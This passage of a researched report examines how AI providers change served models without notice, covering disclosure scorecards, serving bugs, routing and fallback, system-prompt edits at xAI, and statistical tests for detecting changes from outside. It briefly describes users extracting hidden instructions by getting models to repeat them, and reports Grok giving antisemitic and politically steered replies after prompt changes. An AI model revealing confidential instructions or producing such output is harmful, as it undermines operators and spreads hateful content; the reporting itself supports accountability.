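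Most of them probably never read the addendum. On 29 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* mentioned larger usage allowances for some paying subscribers but did not mention Luna. The note about the update probably appeared in OpenAI's separate log for models. A sentence in the chat window telling people to double-check health information after the change would have reached far more of those affected.

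Publishing the regression was still better than hiding it. A provider that reports a decline gets news coverage it could have avoided by not running the comparison. If customers and regulators treat every published regression as a scandal, providers will publish fewer of them.

### A scorecard of nine providers

OpenAI's reports are unusually detailed, so they don't represent the industry as a whole. Abraham and Bucknall compared nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosting companies on four additional questions.

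The main scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs, retirement, safety reports and whether outsiders can monitor a model. Abraham and Bucknall fixed the questions and scoring rules in advance. One of them then scored each company using public documents and ordinary API access, recording a web address, date and exact quotation for each score. Where documents had changed, they looked up archived copies from up to a year earlier. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8.

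| What an outsider could find | Providers |
|---|---|
| A version or date in API model names | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation for fixing an exact version | 5 of 9 |
| Notes on behaviour changes to existing models | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| A list showing which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |
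| A complete chain of custody | 0 of 9 |

A name with a version number can still lead to a different model, as "deepseek-v4-flash" did in September 2026, so the perfect result in the first row means less than it appears to. The alias lists that two of the companies publish are more useful, because developers can check them before and after an unexpected change in output.

None of the seven companies with a comparable consumer chatbot discloses which dated snapshot is answering, and this is the disclosure gap that affects the most people. Abraham and Bucknall did not accept a family name such as "GPT-5", which was sensible because one name can cover several versions, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol's two. A researcher who finds a dangerous answer in ChatGPT cannot tell which API model, if any, would reproduce it.

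Only one person assigned the scores in the scorecard. The second author checked whether the evidence supported them but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would disagree. The number of companies credited with notes on behaviour changes is also inconsistent. It is four of nine in the text but three of nine in the score printed beside it.

The total scores also need careful interpretation because they combine very different things. Cohere came second on points and first as a percentage of the points available to it, yet its terms of use forbid customers from using the service for benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine companies as restricting benchmarking, but for five of them the restriction comes from a broader ban on building competing products, which may not apply to a university researcher.

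The scorecard covers only public evidence, so a zero means that outsiders found no evidence, and the company may still keep excellent internal records. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this, and they recorded some of Meta's answers as unknown because its API was not open to everyone. The zeros that every company received are still the most reliable results. The researchers searched documents, archived pages and software references again for a counterexample to each one, so a single rater's strictness is less likely to explain them.

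### Where the chain of custody breaks

A chain of custody for a model lets an outsider confirm that a published safety result belongs to the version users are getting. It serves the same purpose as the record police keep of everyone who handles a piece of evidence, so that a court can be sure the item in front of it is the one from the scene.

Most companies' model names don't let readers match a safety report to a specific model version. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", while developers request "gpt-5-2025-08-07". According to Abraham and Bucknall, the card does not specify which dated snapshot produced the scores, although OpenAI could have added this in one line of text.

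Anthropic came closest to reporting results for the exact model it released. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, which customers can request by its identifier. But for some dangerous capabilities, Anthropic reported the highest score from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it means that some of the scores come from models that customers cannot get.

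Even when a report names the snapshot, none of the nine companies gives outsiders a way to check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers in use are the ones the company tested. The service returns the model's name with each answer to a developer's request, but the provider's own software writes that name.

Abraham and Bucknall also wanted each version to have its own content policy, but no company met that standard. This seems a less serious failing, because a company can reasonably apply one set of rules to all its users as long as it dates the changes.

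An audit presented in 2026 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, reached the same conclusion. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* covers seven companies that develop models and six that host them. To pass, a company had to name the version it evaluated, show customers which version was being served, and explain which changes in behaviour would lead it to repeat a safety test or limit an earlier claim. No company did all three in public documents. The last requirement goes further than the scorecard's test of a complete chain. It also addresses the problem of partial retesting in OpenAI's August card, because readers could use a published rule to judge when old results still count. Both studies relied on the same kind of public evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than two separate inspections of the companies' systems would be.

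### What a content hash can prove

The hosting company Replicate has a stronger way to name versions. It identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code, and with a good hash function nobody can practically construct a second file with the same code. Replicate also keeps older versions available under their hashes. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other company in their sample.

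Unlike an alias or a dated name, a hash can correctly identify only one file. Replicate's system therefore shows that a commercial service can permanently tie a name to one version, and that the other companies have either chosen not to or not yet done it.

A remote customer who records a model's hash can later verify only that Replicate claims to be using the same version. The customer receives text and a label. To calculate the hash, they would need the file itself, and to know that this file produced the answer, they would need to see inside Replicate's computers. Abraham and Bucknall therefore slightly overstate what the hash allows when they say an evaluator who records it can later verify that the served model is bit-for-bit identical to the tested one.

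The hash also covers only the contents of the file, so a safety classifier or system prompt outside it can change while the hash stays the same. Any change to the file, from a harmless edit to months of retraining, produces a new hash. If a company compresses the weights to save memory, for example, the compressed copy has a different hash even if it gives nearly the same answers. People can use a hash to detect that the file changed, but they need release notes to learn what changed and new tests to learn whether it matters.

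Developers that keep their weights secret could also publish hashes, because a hash does not reveal the weights. OpenAI, for example, could include in a system card the hash of the exact model it tested, with separate hashes for the system prompt and the classifier settings. An inspector with access to its servers could later hash the files in use and compare the results with the published hashes. Until then, outsiders could not confirm that they match.

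An easier improvement, which every provider could make now, is to print the exact API identifier in the safety report and show the version next to each answer in the chat app. Users would still have to trust the label, but it would be a specific claim that an employee, a court or a regulator with access to the company's records could show to be true or false.

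## Changes made without a new name or notice

In the best-documented cases of unannounced change, the provider left the model's weights alone and changed something else, such as the serving software, the router or the system prompt. Some changes were accidental, and the provider found the cause only after weeks of complaints. Others were deliberate, and the provider explained them only after users asked why the answers had changed.

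### Faults in the serving software

In August and early September 2025, three bugs made Claude's answers worse for some users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives dates for all three bugs but reports the share of requests affected for only one.

| Fault | Claude models | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; first fix on 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
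| Corrupted output | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August for Opus, 25 August to 2 September for Sonnet | Not given |
| Faulty choice of the next word | Haiku 3.5, perhaps Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 or 26 August; rollback on 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus 3 | Not given |

The routing bug sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a much larger context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. The problem grew worse after Anthropic made a routine change on 29 August to how it spread requests across its servers. During one hour on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. On Amazon's Bedrock service, which also sells access to Claude, the share never rose above 0.18%. Two customers using Sonnet 4 that week could therefore have correctly reached different conclusions about whether it had got worse.

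About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even a low error rate can affect many people. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted independently, someone who made 45 requests would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The actual errors clustered because the service tended to send follow-up messages to the same server, which spared some users and gave others a long run of bad answers.

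Corrupted output was easier to see. Claude might put a Thai word in the middle of an English reply or make an obvious syntax error in code.

The third bug came from a repair to the sampling logic, which picks each word from the most likely candidates. On Google's TPU chips, some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different candidates first, and the most likely word sometimes vanished from the list. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024 for the setting in which the service always picks the most likely word. On 26 August 2025 it deployed what it thought was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. A shortcut for finding the most likely words sometimes returned completely wrong ones. This happened only with certain configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, and the same prompt could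 work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and small initial groups of users. It said these missed the damage mainly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and the evaluations were noisy. A hypothetical example shows how noise could hide the routing bug. If a model normally succeeds on 80% of a benchmark's 500 tasks, and 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and all fail, the score drops to 79.4%. The standard error of such a score is about 1.8 points, so nobody would notice the drop. A fault in 16% of requests could show up clearly, but only in a test that ran on the live service at the right time. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

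Users got little official information for most of this period. A notice dated 9 September, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), described the Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 faults five weeks after the first bug appeared. Anthropic added Opus 3 on 12 September, according to its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), and published the full explanation five days later. It also denied that it ever reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders cannot check this denial, but one symptom, stray Thai characters in the output, would be an unlikely result of deliberate cost-cutting.

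OpenAI looked into similar complaints about Codex in October 2025 and found no single large cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo [Thibault Sottiaux], 2025) describes how the company compared results across its hardware, software versions and prompts. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. A sampling bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also summarised long conversations more often than before, and its accuracy fell with each summary.

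Some of the trouble may have come from how customers used Codex. They were connecting it to more outside tools, and in OpenAI's tests it performed better with simple set-ups. People who complain that a model has deteriorated may have noticed a real decline in its answers that has another cause.

Anthropic had more quality problems in spring 2026. It traced complaints about Claude Code to three changes, none of which affected the API, according to its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. One change introduced a bug in how the program handled the model's earlier reasoning, which Claude Code normally keeps so that the model can see why it made an edit. On 26 March, Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break by clearing the old reasoning once. Instead, the program cleared it again at every later turn, and Claude kept working without a record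 of why it had made earlier edits. Code reviews, automated tests and internal use all missed the bug, partly because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, wrote that the complaints were "grounded in real problems".

### Routing and quota fallback

ChatGPT's router failed on 7 August 2025, the day GPT-5 launched. Altman said the next day that the outage had lasted for part of launch day and had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. He promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

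OpenAI also switches models on purpose. On 2 September 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. It gave no start date. In late September, subscribers who had picked GPT-4o noticed replies in a different style, and some reported finding another model's name in the data ChatGPT sent to their browsers. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on X that OpenAI was testing the system. He said the system switched models temporarily, one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

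OpenAI had therefore published the policy without telling users when it applied to them. There is a good case for giving someone in distress the model that handles distress best. But that person is unlikely to ask which model is replying, and a sudden change of tone during a painful conversation may be upsetting. A small label under each reply would have told users about the switch without removing the protection.

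Quota fallback is more predictable. In August 2025, OpenAI gave free users ten GPT-5 messages every five hours, according to its help pages, and then switched them to a mini version until the limit reset. OpenAI published this rule, so the switch was not a silent update. But users who aren't counting messages have much the same experience, because the answers get worse after the tenth message. The fallback model can also change, as GPT-6 Luna did in October 2026.

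Fallback also makes benchmark results harder to interpret. LeMagIT's *GPT-5.6 : OpenAI dégaine des modèles moins chers que ceux d'Anthropic* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis put Claude Fable 5 one point ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on its index. The older Opus 4.8 handled some of Fable 5's requests, so the score reflected both models. If Anthropic changed how often that happened, the score could change even if neither model did.

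### The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning budget

Developers can set GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort to one of six levels, from "none" to "max". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists the levels but does not state how much reasoning each one produces. The Decoder's *OpenAI staffer maps out which of GPT-5.6 Sol's five reasoning levels fits* cites an OpenAI employee who warned that Sol's levels do not correspond to those of GPT-5.5.

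A hidden setting called "juice" lies behind the names. In July 2026 users claimed that OpenAI had cut Sol's juice value from 960 to 128 without telling anyone. People usually obtain such figures by getting a model to repeat its hidden instructions. This is weak evidence, because a model can make up a plausible number, and the true value may depend on the product and the level the user has selected. The evidence would be stronger if many new conversations consistently gave one value before a given date and another after it, especially if the model's reasoning also became shorter.

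OpenAI confirmed part of the story. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is learning from Gemini's trouble with usage limits and easing restrictions* (2026), Sottiaux said the company was experimenting with different juice values, particularly where several agents work together. It had briefly lowered the reasoning effort in a test and then restored it, so at least some users had reason to be suspicious.

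The reply, as reported, does not confirm either number or make clear how many people were in the test, how long it lasted, or whether their results got worse. Even if both numbers are right, they do not show that the model did 7.5 times less reasoning, because OpenAI has not published what the units mean. OpenAI could resolve most of this by publishing the dates of the test and the share of users in it.

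OpenAI had a reason to try lower settings. Sol was using up people's allowances quickly, and The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* reports that OpenAI was already changing its defaults to keep users away from needlessly expensive settings. Someone with routine work might accept a little less reasoning in exchange for more messages. But a person who had deliberately picked a high level, and was paying for it, had already chosen more reasoning over extra messages.

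Anthropic handled a similar change more openly. When it lowered Claude Code's default effort in March 2026, a dialog in the program explained why and how to restore the old level. Most users kept the new default, but many still complained that the tool seemed less intelligent.

Other problems in the same week make it harder to tell what the juice test did. *The 272K Reality* (Vaughan, 2026) cites one user's figures for Codex, in which the average time per request rose from about 18 seconds on 12 July to 59 seconds on 19 July. A cut in the reasoning budget should make a model faster, so it cannot explain the slowdown. Vaughan suggests several causes, including the growing number of users after Sol's general release, but none is confirmed.

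The evidence is much better for a cut in Codex's context window, because the program received the limit as a number that users could look up. On 13 July the limit fell from 372,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to 272,000. Codex leaves 5% unused, so the usable space shrank from 353,400 tokens to 258,400. Sol's official page still listed 1,050,000 tokens. With a smaller window, Codex has to summarise a long session sooner, and OpenAI had found in an investigation that repeated summaries reduce accuracy.

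OpenAI gave different accounts of the cut. Android Authority reported on 13 July that the company was reducing the window to save usage. Five days later, OpenAI wrote in the release notes for a new version of Codex that it had "corrected" the figure to 272,000. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI never meant to offer the larger window, but a developer who read only the release notes would have mistaken a deliberate saving for a bug fix. Vaughan points out that OpenAI charges more for an entire session once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, which makes a financial motive likely.

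In August, Sottiaux published instructions for raising the limit to a million tokens. An archived post by Tibo shows he maintained that the default was the best balance of performance and cost. This seems better than a hidden cap, since people with unusually large projects can decide whether the extra space is worth the money.

### System prompts: Grok and Claude Code

One employee can change a chatbot's behaviour by editing its system prompt. In February 2025, users who asked xAI's chatbot Grok to show its instructions found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the instruction without approval and that the company had removed it once users pointed it out.

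A more conspicuous change followed on 14 May, when Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, bypassing the company's usual review. The change directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. xAI promised stricter checks and a 24-hour monitoring team, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It did not name the person responsible.

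In July Grok praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic claims in public replies on X. xAI said on 12 July that an update to the software around the model had accidentally brought back old instructions. The instructions included not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and matching the tone of the post Grok was answering. When users wrote extremist posts, Grok replied in the same tone. xAI found the harmful lines by removing instructions and comparing the results. By its account, the update was live for 16 hours, until the company disabled the bot.

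Users could see that something was wrong in all three cases, but the explanations for May and July come almost entirely from xAI, which had an interest in blaming a rogue edit or an old piece of code. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders see when the official wording changes and object to it, but it cannot guarantee that the published text is the text in use. In the July failure, for example, the old instructions came in through other software.

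Much milder instructions can also do damage. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic told the model in Claude Code to keep the text between its actions to 25 words and its final replies to 100, unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. After users complained, Anthropic ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Its effect on code quality would have been hard to predict from the wording, so a company cannot safely decide from wording alone which prompt edits are too small to mention.

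### When silence is justified

A provider sometimes has to act before it can explain. If a chatbot is praising Hitler or encouraging someone to starve, delaying a fix to write a release note prolongs the harm. But urgency only justifies delaying the explanation. xAI shut off Grok's replies and published its explanation four days later, and OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt on a Sunday night and described the change within the week.

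Secrecy can also keep useful information from attackers. If a company announces that it has just tightened its filter against requests for a particular poison, attackers learn where the filter used to be weak, and perhaps where to look for remaining gaps. This is a serious problem with ordinary software, because many people keep running the old version after the repair comes out. Attackers can't exploit the old version of a hosted model unless the provider still serves it elsewhere, so announcing the change is less risky. Determined attackers will notice a new refusal anyway, since they try hundreds of prompts. Ordinary customers are the most likely to miss it. A provider could publish the date and general subject of the change at once and keep the exact rule secret.

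The number of changes is a stronger reason. While investigating Codex, OpenAI removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn a change on or off for some users, and planned to remove 80 more. OpenAI also reports, in an article on GPT-5.6 Sol's efficiency, that it had the model rewrite the low-level code that runs its models. Most such work does not change the answers. For example, the Codex investigators found two extra line breaks in the text sent to the model and concluded that they made no difference. If a company announced every such edit, few people would read the announcements, and anyone with a complaint could blame a change that happened around the same time.

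But the bugs at Anthropic also came from routine work that was not supposed to affect quality. Anthropic had trouble linking the complaints to its recent changes, and did not at first connect the jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's change in load balancing. A public log with the date of every change to the router, the sampling code, the prompt and the default settings would have given thousands of affected customers a chance to help. Developers could search the log by machine when their results changed, so it would not need to be pleasant to read. Companies would have to reveal a little about their infrastructure, and some users would blame the wrong change, but these drawbacks seem modest compared with a month of unexplained faults.

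Unannounced changes cause more trouble for some than for others. If an update introduces a fault, a company whose product depends on the model may rewrite prompts that were fine, then have to rewrite them again after the provider fixes the fault.

Unannounced changes to settings may lead researchers to publish wrong conclusions. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games whose rules a model has to work out for itself. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on it partly because the test software discarded the model's earlier reasoning and cut off the start of long conversations. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but the result is plausible, since Claude Code's model also became forgetful when it lost its earlier reasoning. If a provider changed such a setting between two studies, the second team could easily attribute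 a large gain or loss to the model itself.

Even a company's own comparisons between models can change from one report to the next. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI warned that its figures for previously launched models came from recent snapshots and might differ slightly from the figures in earlier reports.

People who rely on a chatbot for emotional support are the least able to protect themselves from unannounced changes. They don't run evaluations or read developer forums, and they may take a colder reply as a judgement on something they said.

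Providers can also benefit from openness. After Anthropic's first postmortem, Willison, in *Anthropic*, welcomed the detail but thought the company's reputation for serving its models reliably had taken "a notable hit". A company that expects this reaction may prefer to fix its next fault quietly. But many of Anthropic's customers had noticed the problem before the postmortem, and some had already accused the company of making Claude worse on purpose.

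## Detecting an unannounced change from outside

Customers who suspect that a provider has changed a model can compare the model's current answers with ones they saved earlier. But a language model seldom gives the same answer twice, so the two sets will differ even if nothing has changed. A hypothesis test can show whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

Let P be the probability distribution of the system's answers to a fixed set of prompts at the earlier date, and Q the distribution now. The null hypothesis is that P = Q. The tester measures how far apart the answers collected at the two dates are, then calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if P = Q. If the p-value is below a threshold chosen in advance, often 5%, the tester concludes that the system has changed.

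A 5% threshold is too loose for hourly monitoring, which would produce about 438 false alarms a year from a system that never changed.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Much of the variation is deliberate. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1 the software draws the next token according to the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at T = 0 the software takes the one with the highest score.

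Answers should therefore be identical at T = 0, but in practice they often differ, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. A forum post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab, which identified varying load, and therefore batch size, as the main reason identical requests get different answers. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token.

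Some of OpenAI's API answers include a code called "system_fingerprint", which the company describes as identifying the configuration that served the request. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes over two months by sending the same prompt with the same settings from one account. The snapshot "gpt-4o-2024-05-13" returned 37 different codes, and "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" returned 163. No code accounted for more than 18.8% of the answers from any model name. A customer who treated each new code as a change would get constant alarms, and the codes don't show whether the answers changed, so they don't replace testing. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer API.

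### The 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early attempt to measure such changes. It compares the answers that the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave to the same questions on eight tasks, at a temperature of 0.1.

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime from composite numbers: correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
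| Writing code: directly executable | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Sensitive questions: answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion surveys: answered | 97.6% | 23.4% |
| US medical licensing questions: correct | 86.6% | 82.1% |
| Questions that need several facts: exact answer | 1.2% | 37.8% |

GPT-3.5 improved on the prime-number task over the same months, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The commentary *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the study had measured a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of capability that many people took it to prove. Developers adjust behaviour often and cheaply through fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), whereas capability comes mostly from pre-training. In the first version of the study, all 500 numbers in the mathematics test were prime. The critics tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and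 the June model almost always guessed "composite", without either really checking for divisors.

The figures in the table come from a later version, in which Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers. The June model still called nearly everything composite, recognising only 2.4% of the primes, down from 97.6% in March. But the March model identified about 70% of the composites, which looks better than blind guessing. The choice of numbers probably explains much of this. The critics had excluded numbers with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The March model may have been able to spot even numbers without being able to test whether harder ones were prime.

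The fall in the coding score has a similar explanation. The June model tended to add text around its code, so the output no longer ran without editing. A person could still copy out the code and use it, but a program that ran the whole answer directly would fail. The critics accepted this point. Customers whose products stop working gain little from knowing that the model could still do the job with a different prompt.

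Chen and colleagues deliberately compared two dated versions, so their study is not evidence of a silent update, though people sometimes cite it as such. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), for example, describes the fall from 52% to 10% as having happened "without any version change".

A customer can see whether a change matters by testing the model with questions that have known answers, but repeating the test is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DailyBench, a project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Cheaper methods look for any change in the output without judging whether the output is right.

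### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text of the answers. It scores the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. "The cat sat down" and "The cat lay down" match in three places out of four, if each word is one token. The tester collects several old and several new answers to each prompt and calculates

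D = (average similarity among old answers) + (average similarity among new answers) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new answers)

If two old answers match in 12 places on average, two new answers also match in 12, and an old answer matches a new one in 9, then D = 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If nothing has changed, D should be close to zero. To see how large D could get by chance, the tester shuffles the old and new answers together, splits them at random into two groups, recalculates D, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a D at least as large as the original.

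In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked versions of a model. It could also detect a model fine-tuned for a single round on 1,000 examples, even when the examples were all code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

Gao and colleagues then compared 31 endpoints (each one model as offered by one host) with Meta's published Llama weights. In summer 2024, 11 of the 31 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. The output of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, but this doesn't show that Perplexity had substituted another model. The paper discloses that one of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. Two hosts with no stated connection to the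 researchers also passed every test.

Others have found the method less sensitive. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, used it to look for compressed versions of three smaller models, and its power stayed below 20%. It detected compressed versions of two 70-billion-parameter models more often, but only when they supplied most of the answers. When they supplied a fifth of the answers, the test flagged a change about as often as it would have by chance. A customer could therefore easily miss a change that the provider makes for only some requests.

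A recent variant cuts the cost by asking for very short answers. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, so the frequencies work as a fingerprint. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048, if the tester already has a fingerprint of the genuine model. The method is meant to catch resellers that substitute one model for another. It detected most such substitutions among 16 models, but it is less useful for detecting a small update to the same model.

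### Tracking log-probabilities

Some APIs return the chosen token along with the probabilities of the most likely alternatives, expressed as logarithms. These log-probabilities contain far more information than the text. If a model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 70% to 65%, a tester counting answers would need well over a thousand from before the change and as many from after it to detect the difference reliably. With log-probabilities, a few requests may be enough.

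Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in return. Because of the rounding described above, the log-probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next, so the researchers compare averages. Their statistic is

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where n is the number of different tokens in the returned lists, āᵢ is the average log-probability of token i in the old sample, and b̄ᵢ is its average in the new one. If a token is missing from one of the lists, they give it the lowest value in that list.

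Here is an invented example with two tokens and four requests at each date.

| Request | Old, token A | Old, token B | New, token A | New, token B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.61 | −1.41 |
| 2 | −0.52 | −1.58 | −0.63 | −1.39 |
| 3 | −0.49 | −1.61 | −0.62 | −1.42 |
| 4 | −0.49 | −1.59 | −0.62 | −1.38 |
| Average | −0.50 | −1.60 | −0.62 | −1.40 |

The averages differ by 0.12 for token A and 0.20 for token B, so S = 0.16. There are 70 ways to divide the eight requests into two groups of four. Only the real division and its label-swapped version give an S as large as 0.16, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With ten requests at each date there are 184,756 divisions, so the p-value can be far smaller. Testers then use a random selection of the divisions instead of trying them all.

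To measure how small a change the method can detect, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five downloadable models. They fine-tuned some for 1 to 512 steps, removed some weights from others, and added random noise to the weights of the rest. They compared log-probability tracking with model equality testing and with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The table gives each method's AUC, which is the chance that a comparison involving an altered model gets a higher score than one between two samples from the original. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

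| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking and the algebra questions clearly differ in cost, but their intervals overlap, so the difference in accuracy is uncertain. The prices are based on GPT-4.1's rates and on sending each prompt once an hour, so collecting ten new samples takes ten hours. The largest of the five models had 8 billion parameters, and the researchers designed both the benchmark and the winning method, so an independent test on larger models would be useful.

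Because the method is cheap, the researchers could also test it on real services, querying 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they compared each day's 24 samples with the previous day's and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year, or roughly one every 14 months.

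Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the endpoints served such models, which partly explains the high count, but the rate of suspected changes also differed between providers. OpenAI and xAI, which served their own models, had one suspected change in a combined 9.7 years of monitoring across their endpoints, while the other eight providers had 36 in 33.1 years.

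No provider confirmed any of the changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about early cases. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. The researchers found no changes in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The strict threshold could have hidden small changes, but the result suggests that a pinned OpenAI snapshot behaves more steadily than one would expect from its ever-changing fingerprint codes.

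### Border inputs

Most APIs don't return log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that responded returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces B3IT, a method that needs only the first token of each answer.

B3IT uses prompts, called border inputs, for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. If the scores of two tokens differ by d, the temperature formula makes the higher-scoring one exp(d/T) times as likely as the other. Tied tokens are equally likely at any temperature. If an update moves their scores apart by 0.01, the odds at T = 1 shift from 50–50 to about 50.2–49.8, which nobody would notice. At T = 0.001, the higher-scoring token becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other, so the tester sees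 only one answer from a prompt that used to give two.

Rounding makes exact ties, which should otherwise be extremely rare, common enough to find by trial and error. The tester sends many very short prompts three times each at T = 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference. Each later check needs only three answers per prompt.

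Three answers to a single prompt are too few to show whether the model has changed. If two tokens are equally likely, all three answers match 25% of the time even when the model hasn't changed, and with five prompts, this happens for at least one of them 76% of the time. The researchers therefore average the difference from the reference over all five prompts. In their field test, they also required a change to last at least four days.

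In tests on altered versions of nine downloadable models, B3IT detected the changes with an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, checking hourly. A version of model equality testing adapted to temperature 0 reached an AUC of 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

Of 131 commercial endpoints, 73% had at least one border input among the first 1,000 prompts. More prompts, and extra requests for models that always reason before answering, raised this to 78%. The researchers chose endpoints with an average price of no more than $0.50 per million tokens, so the share could differ for the most expensive models. The search failed on two endpoints because the host hid the model's reasoning, including the first token.

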